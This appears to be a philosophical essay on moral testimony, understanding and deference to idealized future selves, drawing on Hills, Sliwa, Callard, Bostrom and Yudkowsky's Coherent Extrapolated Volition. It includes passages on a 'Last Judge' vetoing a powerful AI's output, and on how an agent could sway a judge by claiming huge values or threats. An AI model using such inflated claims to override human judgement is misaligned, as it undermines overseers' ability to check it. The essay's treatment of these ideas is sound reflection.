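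Hills also thinks that people can understand without knowing. Suppose you read in a very inaccurate textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for the deaths of millions, and you judge that he was evil. You were lucky that the book was right about this, so Hills thinks you don't know that he was evil, but you may still understand why he was. Similarly, Ruth could follow the doctor's reasoning perfectly even if he had picked up another patient's file, so a judge who understands an argument still has to check its facts.

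### Taking somebody's word for it

Hills thinks that people who can work out a moral question for themselves should usually do so. She is chiefly concerned with pure moral testimony, in which someone states a moral verdict without giving reasons. Suppose a seriously ill friend asks you to help her kill herself. You ask your priest, whose judgement you rightly respect, and he says you may. Hills says that you both now know what to do, but only the priest has responded to the reasons for it. If you help your friend because he said so, you do the right thing, but your act isn't fully "morally worthy", meaning that you didn't do it for the reasons that make it right.

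In *Moral Testimony*, Hills discusses an objection from Julia Markovits. If a doctor tells me to take a medicine, I have a good reason to take it, so I seem to be doing the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that the doctor is responding to evidence about the medicine, whereas I am responding to what the doctor said.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that there is nothing especially wrong with taking someone's word on a moral question. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's, to pay more. We can suppose that they know his parents would happily agree, so they aren't asking how his parents would feel. They would save money if the answer was yes, so they distrust their own judgement, ask a friend and accept her answer. Sliwa thinks this is a good way to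 deal with their bias. If they reconsidered the question afterwards, they might talk themselves out of an answer they didn't like.

People may also ask a friend because she is better at this sort of judgement. Sliwa compares noticing unfairness to reading an X-ray. Someone who has seen many X-rays can tell signs of disease from harmless white blotches, and a beginner who is unsure should ask her.

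Some of Sliwa's cases do seem disturbing. A man watching a child drown phones a friend to find out whether saving the child is worth ruining his new suit. Sliwa thinks we are disturbed by his ignorance, and that someone so ignorant is right to ask. In a case that Sliwa takes from Hills, Eleanor accepts on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Sliwa thinks this is disturbing because thoughtful people disagree about meat, so Eleanor's belief depends on which friend she happened to ask. You would have the same problem if experts disagreed about whether your painting was a genuine Monet and you simply believed one of them.

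Hills agrees that these factors explain some of our unease about moral testimony, but says it is still disputed whether they explain all of it. In practice, she and Sliwa would often give the same advice. Hills accepts that people who lack the relevant experience, or who are bad at weighing values, may do better to trust someone else. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, and who should believe the women he knows when they say a man is sexist.

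Carlsmith lacks the relevant experience, but he can't use Sliwa's defence as it stands. On her view, he would need reason to believe that his adviser is reliable on this particular question, and he would need to know that equally good advisers don't disagree about it. If other enlarged versions of him would have preferred a world of crystals, he is in the same position as the owner of the disputed Monet.

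One reason Carlsmith might give for trusting himself over the enlarged self is that, as the philosopher Sarah McGrath argued, we can't check a person's moral judgement without relying on our own. Sliwa replies that we can't independently check our own moral judgement either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer it. Carlsmith's liking for puppies seems no easier to verify than the enlarged self's liking for machines, but he at least knows what he likes about puppies.

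### When a verdict is enough

*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that moral understanding has a value that mere knowledge lacks, but denies that this makes it bad to rely on testimony. A person can accept a verdict first and look for the reasons afterwards. For example, Ruth can believe the nurse on Monday and still ask the doctor for the reasons on Thursday.

Until Thursday, the nurse's verdict is enough for many purposes. Ruth can use it to decide whether to help her father arrange his tests, and to reassure her brother. She can also truthfully say that the decision was good. To tell her brother what the doctor was thinking, she would need to know the doctor's reasons, but she could pass them on without understanding them.

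If circumstances change, Ruth needs to understand why waiting was right. Suppose the next test shows that the tumour has begun to grow quickly. If she knows only that waiting was right, she can't tell that it may now be wrong. She also needs to understand the doctor's reasoning to say where it went wrong, or to credit him with good judgement rather than just a good result. And she would need to endorse his reasons before she could honestly defend the decision to her father as her own view.

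Carlsmith wants more than a verdict on which of the two worlds to choose, though one he could trust would seem to be enough. He also wants to know whether the enlarged self has made a mistake about value, and he can't look for one in reasoning he doesn't understand.

### The student who can't stay awake

Ruth came to understand the doctor in an afternoon because she already cared about what he was trying to achieve. A judge who sees no value in the agent's aim has more to learn. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses how people do this learning in the chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) and the book *Aspiration* (2018). Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018) quotes her saying she wants to explain how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about.

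Her main example is a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. *Aspiration*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, mentions that this student has to work to stay awake. A music lover listens because the music is worth hearing, but the student can't yet listen for that reason because she mostly finds it dull. She might promise herself some chocolate if she stays to the end of a concert. But chocolate can't be her whole reason for being there, since she could buy some without going to the concert.

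Callard says the student has a "proleptic" reason, which is roughly one that anticipates a better reason she hopes to have later. The student dimly senses that the music is worth appreciating, but she knows that her sense of its value is defective and wants to improve it. Callard thinks she can therefore be rational in taking the class even though she can't yet say properly what is good about the music.

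The student may instead be curious, or want something to talk about with a friend who loves opera. In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson (2024) asks why the student might take the class and criticises Callard's idea that the student has a partial grasp of the music's value. It is hard to say how much someone grasps of a value she can't yet describe. But a student who only wanted to please her friend could stop once she had learned a few things to say about Verdi, whereas Callard's student would be disappointed if that was all she got from the class.

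Suppose another woman joins a group whose leader promises her a kind of inner peace she can't yet imagine. She also dimly senses something valuable, knows she doesn't appreciate it properly, and wants to. Even if the leader is a fraud, on the first evening she may have as good a proleptic reason as the music student. So a proleptic reason can make it rational to pursue something without showing that there is anything valuable to find.

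We can tell the two women apart more easily a few months later. The music student may notice that the cellos are playing the violins' opening tune, which she couldn't hear before and can check in the score. She finds some pieces moving and others tedious, including a few her teacher loves. She also recognises something in the pieces that she already enjoyed in pop songs, where the last chorus comes back slightly changed. The other woman has learned to repeat the leader's phrases. Whenever she says she feels no peace, the leader tells her she needs more sessions.

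These signs aren't conclusive. A good music teacher also tells bored students to keep going, and a fraud can teach a breathing exercise that helps people relax. The most worrying sign is a teacher who would never accept that a student had tried properly and found nothing there. Both women would be sensible to decide in advance how long they will try before giving up, and to keep talking to people outside the class or the group.

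Callard's student also has less to decide than a judge does. Her proleptic reason supports going to the class, where the worst result may be some wasted evenings. It doesn't justify calling the music magnificent after her first concert, and if someone asks her then, she should say that she can't tell yet.

### What the judge would need

We can work out what a judge needs by taking things away from Ruth one at a time and seeing what she can no longer assess.

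- **The facts of the outcome**, or the likely facts if it is still in the future. If Ruth doesn't know how often the operation causes incontinence, she can't tell whether the doctor is right to worry about it.
- **The alternatives the agent rejected.** Waiting sounds negligent if the alternative is a safe cure, and sensible if the alternative is a dangerous operation. If the doctor never considered radiotherapy, Ruth should know that too.
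- **The aims the decision serves.** The doctor may want George to have some good years, or he may want to save the hospital money. Ruth might approve of the decision for the first purpose and distrust it for the second.
- **The trade-offs.** Ruth and the doctor both want George to be comfortable, calm and alive. They disagree about how much physical comfort it is worth risking for his peace of mind, and she can't find this out from a list of the doctor's aims.
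- **Enough experience or concepts to see why the aims matter.** Someone who had never been afraid could know everything else about the case and still think of George's sleepless nights as a minor problem with his sleep.

A judge can often criticise a decision without having all of this. If Ruth learns that the doctor never considered radiotherapy, she has found a fault in how he decided, even if waiting turns out to be best. A judge usually needs to know more to approve of a decision, because there might be a fault in what she hasn't yet learned.

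Someone could show most of Hills's abilities without the last item on the list. A man with no interest in dogs might study breed standards so carefully that he can predict the winner of any dog show. He could explain each verdict in his own words and say how it would change if the winner had shorter ears. He would understand why the dog won, but he may see nothing good about a dog with ears of the right length.

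Hills would presumably say that he understands the judges' verdicts but not the dogs' value, since he doesn't himself judge the dogs to be valuable. Sliwa objected, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that Hills's account can't explain why first-hand experience matters for moral understanding. She argued that moral understanding is just the ability to know right from wrong. If Sliwa is right about experience, a judge may need to have been frightened or ill, or at least close to someone who was, to fully appreciate some reasons.

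### A treatment, a new piece of music and the world of light

The table applies the list to Ruth, to the concertgoer who hears a new piece as noise, and to Carlsmith.

| What the judge needs | George's treatment | The new piece | The world of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Test results and risks | The notes, and how they fit together | He sees light and mirrors, but has no concept of what the machines compute |
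| Alternatives | An operation or radiotherapy | Other ways the composer could have written it | The puppies, and perhaps worlds he couldn't imagine |
| Aims | More good years | Perhaps to hold attention without a tune | Something "a bit like happiness" |
| Trade-offs | Comfort against peace of mind | Pleasant moments against the tension of the whole | Unknown |
| Experience or concepts | She has been ill and afraid | She can acquire them by listening | He may need a different mind |

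Explanation can fill nearly every gap in Ruth's column. The doctor can tell her his reasons as well as his verdict, and Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, think it much less clear that there is a problem with accepting moral reasons on someone's word than with accepting a verdict that way. Croce (2019) reports in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* that philosophers still dispute whether testimony can also pass on understanding. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that it can when the speaker engages the hearer's own thinking. The doctor might do this by asking Ruth what she would advise for a man of 50, and correcting her if she gets it wrong.

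Explanation is useful to the concertgoer but probably not enough. Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, discusses extending Hills's account from morality to art. On the extended account, the concertgoer should be able to explain why the piece is good and apply the explanation to other music. A critic could tell her that the composer left out the melody so that listeners would notice the changes in tone colour. He could play her a passage with its strangest chord and then without it. She might soon be able to predict that a louder middle section would spoil the piece, but still not enjoy it.

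She would have to get the rest by listening, as Callard's student does. This may take years, and she may then find that the piece was as bad as it first sounded. But the people who appreciate it have ears and brains much like hers, so there is no obvious reason she couldn't learn to hear what they hear.

Carlsmith has several problems, and it isn't clear which of them explanation could solve. One is that the full explanation may be too long for him, though this alone needn't prevent him from assessing the machines. No engineer can keep every part of an airliner in mind at once, but engineers can check the parts separately and explain to each other how they fit together. If the machines were only complicated, the enlarged self could give Carlsmith a summary and let him inspect any part he liked.

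Carlsmith may also lack a concept that he could build from ones he already has. A child who doesn't know what interest is can't understand why her parents chose one mortgage over another, but she can learn about interest from examples with pocket money. The enlarged self may be able to teach him in the same way, if it is patient and he lives long enough to learn.

But the judge may lack a capacity. Someone born without a sense of smell could study perfume and become very good at predicting which perfumes people will buy. Still, she couldn't find out what she was missing by trying a perfume, as someone who has never tasted pineapple could by eating some, and better explanations wouldn't help her.

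Carlsmith could test how far explanation will take him with something like Hills's similar cases. The enlarged self could show him many slightly altered versions of its world and tell him which of them it would still want. Then it could show him ten new ones and ask him to guess which it would want. If he got all ten right, it would probably not be luck. He would have picked up on something the enlarged self cares about, and might have learned a lot about its trade-offs. But like the man at the dog show, he might only have learned to predict the choices without understanding the reasons for them.

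Carlsmith could still accept the enlarged self's word that the machines are good. As Hills reports, the philosopher Robert Howell worries that a moral belief taken on trust may be isolated from the person's other beliefs and may lack the usual feelings and motives. Hills replies that these might develop later. That seems likely for someone who learns from a friend that she should give more to charity, because she already knows what poverty is and can start to notice it. It seems less likely for Carlsmith, whose belief about the machines would have very little to connect with.

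If Carlsmith lacks a capacity needed to understand the machines, his enlarged self could give it to him only by altering his mind. The present Carlsmith would then have to decide again how far to trust the altered one. But the enlarged self could still explain many things to the present Carlsmith, such as whether anything in its world suffers, whether the machines could be stopped, and what other worlds it considered. His limited brain wouldn't excuse a refusal to answer these questions.

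## How far should one act on preferences one cannot yet understand?

Suppose the enlarged self answers every question Carlsmith can ask. Nothing in its world suffers, someone could stop the machines, and it considered many other worlds before choosing this one. Carlsmith still can't see why the machines are worth having. He has to decide how much weight to give a preference he would have only after many changes to his mind.

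### Goods beyond human reach

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) suspects that people are missing some goods, much as chimpanzees can't appreciate philosophy. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities, eventually producing "posthumans" with far greater capacities than ours. Bostrom thinks that what posthumans cared about might be expressible in ordinary sentences that we lack the brainpower to understand. He compares this to our inability to visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions.

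None of this shows that the missing goods exist, since many of the ways of living we can't imagine are presumably worthless. Bostrom claims only that there is a serious possibility of something very precious outside the human range, and that this is a reason to find out.

Bostrom uses Lewis's dispositional theory of value to argue that exploring the posthuman realm needn't require giving up our present values. We may have no desire for some posthuman good because we lack the faculties to become acquainted with it. On Lewis's theory, it is still one of our values if we would want to want it once we were acquainted with it. By exploring the posthuman realm, we would then be finding out what we already value.

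The argument depends on whether the disposition belongs to the present person. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Sand isn't fragile, even though someone could melt it into a glass that would break. If Carlsmith could appreciate the machines only after growing a brain the size of a galaxy, he may not have a disposition to value them now, just as sand isn't fragile before it becomes glass.

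Bostrom accepts that some changes might replace a person instead of improving them, but he thinks people can survive large additions to their abilities. Education can transform someone's intellectual life without ending their existence, and gaining a capacity usually threatens a person's identity less than losing one. This argument is convincing for education, but much less so for a mind that differs from ours more than ours differs from a chimpanzee's.

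Another objection, from Rubin (2009), is that remaking human beings could change the meaning of our aims in ways we can't now understand. If so, the enlarged self may sincerely call its aim "a bit like happiness" even though the aim retains very little of what Carlsmith means by "happiness".

### Why not become a pod person?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people can reasonably refuse goods that don't suit human lives. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies, 2017) discusses Agar's example from the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace human beings with "pod people" who have no troubling emotions and want above all to convert everyone else. Agar doesn't think being a pod person is objectively bad, because pod people are satisfied with their lives. But he thinks it would be a mistake for a human being to become one, even if she knew she would be glad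 of it afterwards.

Agar also argues that enhancement can destroy the goods people find within an activity. A chess player with a powerful computer in her head might win more prizes, but she would lose the experience of slowly developing her talent. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, he adds that we care about Jane Austen's novels because of what we learn from them about human beings, so a reader who was no longer much like us might care little about them.

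Davies thinks the argument works better if it is about a person's own values rather than those of her species. He imagines a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is well within the human range, but she still has reason to resist the change. Davies connects this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we should have some bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Cohen thinks we have a reason not to destroy a beautiful statue, even to make a better one.

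People with bad values can use the same defence. *Truly Human Enhancement*, a review of Agar's book of that name, points out that segregationists in the American South also saw the civil rights movement as a threat to their fundamental values. The reviewer wonders whether Agar is in a comparable position. Agar could reply that losing a prejudice is a smaller change than losing the capacity for love. But as the segregationists' case illustrates, people's attachment to their values doesn't show that those values are worth keeping.

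Carlsmith's choice is not quite the one Agar discusses, because nobody is asking him to become the enlarged self or give up his friends. He is choosing between two worlds that don't exist yet, so a bias towards existing things doesn't favour the puppies. Agar's argument still explains how Carlsmith could reasonably prefer a world he can recognise as good without claiming that the other world is worse.

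### Benjamin Franklin in our world

A stranger's horror at a world may be a poor guide to its value. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. We should expect to feel the same about a good future, partly because it would improve on things we take for granted.

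Yudkowsky tested this by inventing a world from ideas that he found offensive but could imagine defending. One of these ideas was to abolish textbooks and keep scientific knowledge secret, so that everyone could have the pleasure of discovery. He soon found the world so attractive that he had to make an effort to resist it. That might mean he had overcome a prejudice, or only that he had spent too long imagining a world he had designed.

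He doesn't think being shocking makes a future good. Most possible changes are for the worse, and he calls the inference from "I shock you" to "I'm right" an annoying fallacy. A comment on the LessWrong post *utopian hope versus reality* raises a further doubt. A visitor from the past might be impressed by our health and comfort and still be appalled that almost nobody shared his values. His horror would then be an accurate response to the loss of what he cared about, not a failure to see that things had improved.

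Even so, Franklin could ask why we allow most of the things that shocked him, and he would understand many of the answers. Carlsmith, by contrast, can't see the point of the machines of light, though they don't shock him.

### Spread, muddle and distance

This difference matters for Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should be guided by people's idealised wishes. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it holds the diamond, which is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

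Most questions about what someone would want are harder than this one. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which the answer can become less useful as a guide:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Perhaps the best anyone can say is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
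- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self, and how far the steps leading to it were less than firm.

A short-distance volition is one you would readily accept if someone explained it, such as Fred's volition to have box B. A medium-distance volition is one that would become obvious in retrospect, but only after a lot of education and argument. Yudkowsky treats Fred's volition not to kill Steve as medium-distance. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan.

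A long-distance volition is one that your present self finds blankly incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from outrageous or annoying. Much of what shocked Franklin might therefore be at medium distance, while the enlarged self's preference for the machines is clearly at long distance.

A preference can be distant because it is hard to understand or because no secure steps lead to it, and either can be true without the other. You may be unable to follow a mathematical proof with a million steps, even though every step is secure. A preference caused by a blow to the head may be easy to describe, but no secure steps lead to it. Carlsmith should worry more about whether the steps are secure, though his trouble understanding the preference makes this hard for him to check.

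Yudkowsky thinks someone should act on what a friend would want on reflection only when that is close to what the friend wants now. People are bad at predicting what others would want on reflection, and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI needs different precautions, because it might make these predictions much better and could do far more damage by granting a foolish request.

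### Eighty per cent cheesecake

Yudkowsky proposed that distance, spread and muddle should weaken positive instructions more quickly than warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason that we could understand. He thinks this may not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

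The rule seems sensible here because of what people would lose under each policy if the prediction were wrong. Protecting some cheesecakes takes a few freezers and leaves people free to do almost anything else. Devoting their lives to cheesecake would use up time they could have spent on things they already had reason to value. If the prediction were right, people who had kept the cheesecakes could still change their minds.

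Yudkowsky says that preventing one narrow range of outcomes should need less agreement than steering humanity into one. The important difference between instructions is therefore how many futures they rule out, not whether they are worded as prohibitions. "Don't do anything except eat cheesecake" is worded as a prohibition, but it would rule out almost everything.

The rule doesn't help Carlsmith much, because he has only two options. The enlarged self warned him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, which sounds like the sort of warning Yudkowsky wanted to take seriously. But if Carlsmith can't choose the puppies, he has to create the machines, so the veto amounts to an instruction. The asymmetry can protect him only if he has a third option, such as waiting.

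In the published paper, Yudkowsky calls the essay "already obsolete" after only two days. He demoted the rules about agreement and influence, including the asymmetry, to optional features of a society that people might later choose to live in, because he feared the rules would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. But the asymmetry seems to have kept some of its appeal for him, since later in the paper he suggests letting medium-distance wishes guide the AI as long as they don't conflict with long-distance vetoes.

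### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if the AI worked as designed and still harmed people. He suggested that the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted result before it took effect and answer only yes or no. He wasn't sure whether a safe design would need such a person, but he didn't intend to trust the AI's answer blindly.

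The Last Judge can stop the process but can't adjust the result to suit her own taste. Yudkowsky would likewise let the programmers shut the process down but not steer it. If the first version failed, he would let them try about two more. Choosing among three versions gives them about 1.6 bits of influence (log₂ 3). Choosing among sixteen would give them four bits, which he thought would come too close to picking the future they liked best.

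Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A veto based on that disgust would have blocked a moral improvement.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Last Judge initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the process worked. A good result would disgust her 90% of the time, and a bad one 95% of the time. If she feels disgusted, the chance falls only to 79%. But suppose she instead sees people begging someone to stop what is happening to them. If she would see this in 1% of good results and 30% of bad ones, the chance falls from 80% to about 12%.

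The Last Judge could fairly veto a result because it involves suffering that she recognises and nobody can explain, or because the process ignored the people it was meant to represent. Yudkowsky jokes that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, read meaning into its waving leaves, and call this Fred's extrapolated volition. The Last Judge could reject recommendations produced this way without understanding them.

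Yudkowsky gives a harder case, in which infants develop into strange beings of their own instead of growing up as humans. The Last Judge sees their parents weeping and reads wise-sounding arguments that this is right. Yudkowsky admits that he would not get ten such questions right, so the consequences of a veto may matter a great deal. He says that stopping the AI before it begins would leave humanity no worse off, but he also expected careless programmers to destroy the world if nobody built a safe AI first. A veto could then remove humanity's only chance of preventing this.

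### How a large number defeats doubt

Carlsmith might seem able to avoid these difficulties by comparing expected values. Suppose the puppy world is worth 10 to him, and the strange world is worth 100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The strange world's expected value is then 100p, which is higher than the puppy world's if p is greater than 0.1.

The idealisation might also have gone wrong and led him to something bad. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, and the result would be worth −100. If p is now the chance that the strange world is worth 100 when the idealisation has gone well, its expected value is

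0.8 × 100p − 0.2 × 100 = 80p − 20

This is greater than 10 only if p is greater than 37.5%. Someone who can see nothing good in the machines could reasonably think p is lower and choose the puppies.

But the 100 was only the enlarged self's claim. If it claims instead that its world is worth a million, and Carlsmith leaves everything else unchanged, he should create the machines even if p is less than one in 20,000. The middle column of the table shows how quickly the required p falls as the claimed value rises. In the last column, a failure is as bad as a success would be good.

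| Claimed value of the strange world | p needed if a failure is worth −100 | p needed if a failure is as bad as a success is good |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.75% | 26.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00375% | Just over 25% |

Carlsmith might lower p as the claim grows, since an enlarged self that had gone wrong could say "a million" as easily as "a hundred". But larger claims will still be more persuasive unless p falls at least in proportion to their size. If he thinks a claim ten times larger is half as likely to be true, the expected gain is still five times larger. He would have to think it at most a tenth as likely for the expected gain not to grow.

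The last column offers more protection, since an agent that could create something of enormous value might also create something enormously bad. But it is unclear whether most failures would be like this. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures that remain complex and intelligent while everything we care about gradually disappears. The complexity of such a world would be no reason to value it, but the world might be merely worthless, not a loss of a million to set against a possible gain of a million.

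Yudkowsky's asymmetry doesn't prevent this swamping if it is only a discount. Suppose Carlsmith divides every incomprehensible benefit by 100. The enlarged self can cancel the discount by claiming 100 times as much. And if Carlsmith doesn't discount warnings, the enlarged self can instead sway him with a large threat, by telling him that choosing the puppies would destroy something worth a million.

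A minimum standard of confidence would prevent the swamping. Carlsmith could, for example, refuse to act on any incomprehensible benefit, however large, unless he was 95% sure it was real. This fits the cheesecake case, where an 80% chance of enormous value wasn't enough. It is also closer to what Yudkowsky wrote, since he asked for much higher standards of predictability and agreement before acting on such a preference.

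But refusing an 80% chance of something wonderful is strange if the other 20% is harmless. A patient would happily accept a safe treatment that cured four people out of five. She trusts that figure because doctors have counted the people it cured. There are no such records for distant future selves, and the 80% comes from the same extrapolation that is in doubt, so a strict standard makes more sense there. Even then, any exact cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and an enlarged self that knew Carlsmith's standard might try to meet it.

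Yudkowsky adds a different safeguard when he considers handing the world over to a volition that nobody can understand. He could accept this, but he "would want there to be a comprehensible reason". He would let people's medium-distance volitions decide whether to trust their long-distance ones. Carlsmith could similarly ask a slightly improved version of himself whether to trust a further improved version. He might understand why the first version trusted the second, even if he understood none of the second's own reasons.

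### Sharing the decision with a future self

Perhaps Carlsmith should count the enlarged self's values alongside his own. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that people whose values may change should make decisions using a weighted average of their different selves' values.

In one of his cases, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values, and she would find police work frustrating because it leaves little room for self-direction. But if she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

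Suppose conservation scores 8 and police work scores 4 by her present values, but police work would score 8.5 by the values it would give her. Conservation wouldn't change her values, so it scores 8 however her present and future selves are weighted. If they count equally, police work averages 6.25 and she should choose conservation. Police work scores higher only if her present self gets less than about 11% of the weight.

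The same method can easily favour the machines of light. Suppose Carlsmith's present self gives the puppies 10 and the machines 0, while his enlarged self gives the machines 100 and the puppies 0. Even if his present self has 90% of the weight, the machines win by 10 to 9, because the enlarged self's large number again outweighs his doubts.

But these two selves may have no common scale, just as Carlsmith's ten idealised selves had none. One method Pettigrew considers is the Zero-One Rule, which gives each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. This rule would favour the machines only if the enlarged self had more than half the weight. Its drawback is that a self that barely cares gets as much influence as one that cares desperately, but it prevents a self from gaining influence just by reporting large numbers.

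It is also unclear why the enlarged self should have any weight. Aneri would become the police officer, but Carlsmith could create the machines and remain as he is. And a future self's approval may be a poor reason to act even when that self is certain to exist. Pettigrew's Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. She could avoid the risk by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love that child and be glad she had it instead of another, but most people would still tell her to wait.

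### Guessing what an ideal reasoner would expect

Carlsmith might prefer to defer to an ideal version of himself about the facts without adopting its values. *Whose expected value?* (Clifton, 2025) suggests something similar for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. They often talk about "the" expected value of a charity, although expected values depend on somebody's beliefs. Clifton suggests they may mean the value expected by an ideal agent who has the same evidence as us but reasons vastly better.

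We don't know what this agent would expect, but we can have beliefs about it. Clifton's principle, Ideal Reflection, uses these beliefs to compare two options. If X and Y are the unknown values of the options, and E* is the ideal agent's expectation, then

E[X] > E[Y] if and only if E[E*[X]] > E[E*[Y]]

We should expect X to be better than Y exactly when we expect the ideal agent to give X the higher expected value.

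Suppose Carlsmith thinks there is a 30% chance that an ideal reasoner would value the machines at 80 and a 70% chance that it would value them at −10. His expectation for the machines should then be 24 − 7, or 17, so he should prefer them to the puppies at 10. But he had to make up the 30% and the 80, with no better basis than he had for p. If he gave even a 1% chance to an ideal expectation of a million, that would add 10,000 to the total and outweigh everything else.

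Clifton acknowledges that the principle has limits, since there may be no uniquely correct way to specify the ideal agent (a problem he attributes to Carlsmith), and asking what that agent would think might leave people far more uncertain than before. A reader commenting on *Whose expected value?* adds that the principle doesn't tell people what to value. That is a serious limitation for Carlsmith, because his ignorance is about ends.

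Carlsmith may still find it useful to ask what an ideal version of himself would think, because he needn't assume that his enlarged self is that ideal version. He can treat the enlarged self's enthusiasm as one piece of evidence about what the ideal version would expect, and give it less weight if he suspects that the enlargement changed more than his reasoning.

### Waiting and trying things out

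If Carlsmith can postpone the choice, he has the third option that Yudkowsky's asymmetry requires. Yudkowsky wanted his proposal to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he advised going slowly afterwards. Bostrom similarly thinks that people may need to explore posthuman life carefully and incrementally before they know which parts of themselves they are willing to give up.

Suppose p is 50% and a failure is again worth −100. The strange world then has a 40% chance of being worth 100, a 40% chance of being worth nothing and a 20% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 20, so Carlsmith would choose it over the puppies if he had to decide immediately. If he could first learn exactly what the strange world was worth by waiting, he would create it only in the best case and choose the puppies otherwise, which would raise his expected result to 46.

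He may never learn that much, because he can't tell a wonderful arrangement of light from a worthless one. But suppose he could find out from a trial only whether the world was one of the disasters, perhaps because a disaster would involve suffering he could recognise. He would then choose the puppies in the 20% of cases that failed the trial and the strange world in the rest, for an expected result of 42. So he could get most of the benefit of full knowledge without learning what made the machines good. But this only works if he can see the disasters, and a trial could miss one that took a thousand years to develop.

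Waiting can also do harm. Bostrom points out that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies he hopes for, and he takes this as a reason to move as quickly as safety allows. He puts safety first because extinction would end the exploration altogether. *Why safety is not safe* warns that humanity may have a limited window of opportunity that will not reopen. Carlsmith would do better to choose the machines at once if the chance of losing both worlds during his trial were more than about 52%.

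Trials can also harm their participants. Agar argues that healthy, comfortable people would be unlikely to volunteer for the first experiments in greatly extending human life, so researchers would pay poor and desperate people to take the risks. His reviewer agrees that this would be wrong, but considers the prediction speculative. The machines of light may raise no such problem if they really aren't conscious, although Carlsmith has only the enlarged self's assurance that they aren't.

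If Carlsmith tried out the enlarged self's mind instead of its world, the trial would change the person who had to assess it. Someone who became a pod person for a week wouldn't ask to be changed back. *Weak transhumanism* describes the related fear that radically enhanced people would find their old experiences boring and irrelevant, and proposes more moderate enhancements. Small steps would let each version of Carlsmith understand the next one fairly well. But if each step independently had a 95% chance of preserving what he most cared about, there would be only about a 36% chance of it surviving all twenty steps. He would do better to have an unenhanced friend check on him for warning signs they had agreed on beforehand.

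Even a trial of the machines alone might be harder to end than to begin. Suppose Carlsmith runs a small cluster of them for a year and still sees only light and mirrors, but the enlarged self begs him not to destroy something precious. By the rule about cheesecakes, he should take this warning much more seriously than the original advice to build the machines. If he hasn't decided in advance what would justify switching them off, his reversible trial may become permanent.

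## Whose ideals should be used to judge another agent's world?

Carlsmith's enlarged self could at least tell him that he might have become that self. Suppose instead that aliens designed the world of light and mirrors and assure him that it is wonderful, but no version of Carlsmith would ever have thought of it.

The judge could evaluate the aliens' world by his own idealised preferences, asking what he would think of the machines if he fully understood them. He could use the aliens' idealised preferences, asking whether they would still want the machines if they were better informed and thought more carefully. Or he could use a standard independent of both, as a value realist would, and ask whether the machines are really worth having. The judge's ideals were hard to tell from the agent's when the agent was an improved version of the judge, but the aliens' ideals may have nothing in common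 with his.

An idealising subjectivist can say that the machines are good for the aliens and not for Carlsmith. That may be true, but it doesn't settle which world Carlsmith should create.

### A heap of 91 pebbles

In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a people called the Pebblesorters, who care about making heaps with the correct number of pebbles. They judge by intuition and can't say what makes a number correct. Three thousand years ago, their leader Biko made a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his followers made many more like it. Over the centuries, educated sorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they scattered all these heaps, including Biko's own.

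The correct heap sizes are the prime numbers, so 91 is incorrect because it is 7 × 13. An outsider who knows some arithmetic therefore understands the sorters' reasons better than they do. She can warn them that they will regret a heap of 1,957, which is 19 × 103. But like the man who could predict the winner of any dog show, she may see nothing good in a heap of 97, which is prime.

Carlsmith's failure to see anything good in the machines might not be due to ignorance. If the aliens' aim is as simple as making prime heaps, he could easily understand it and still prefer the puppies.

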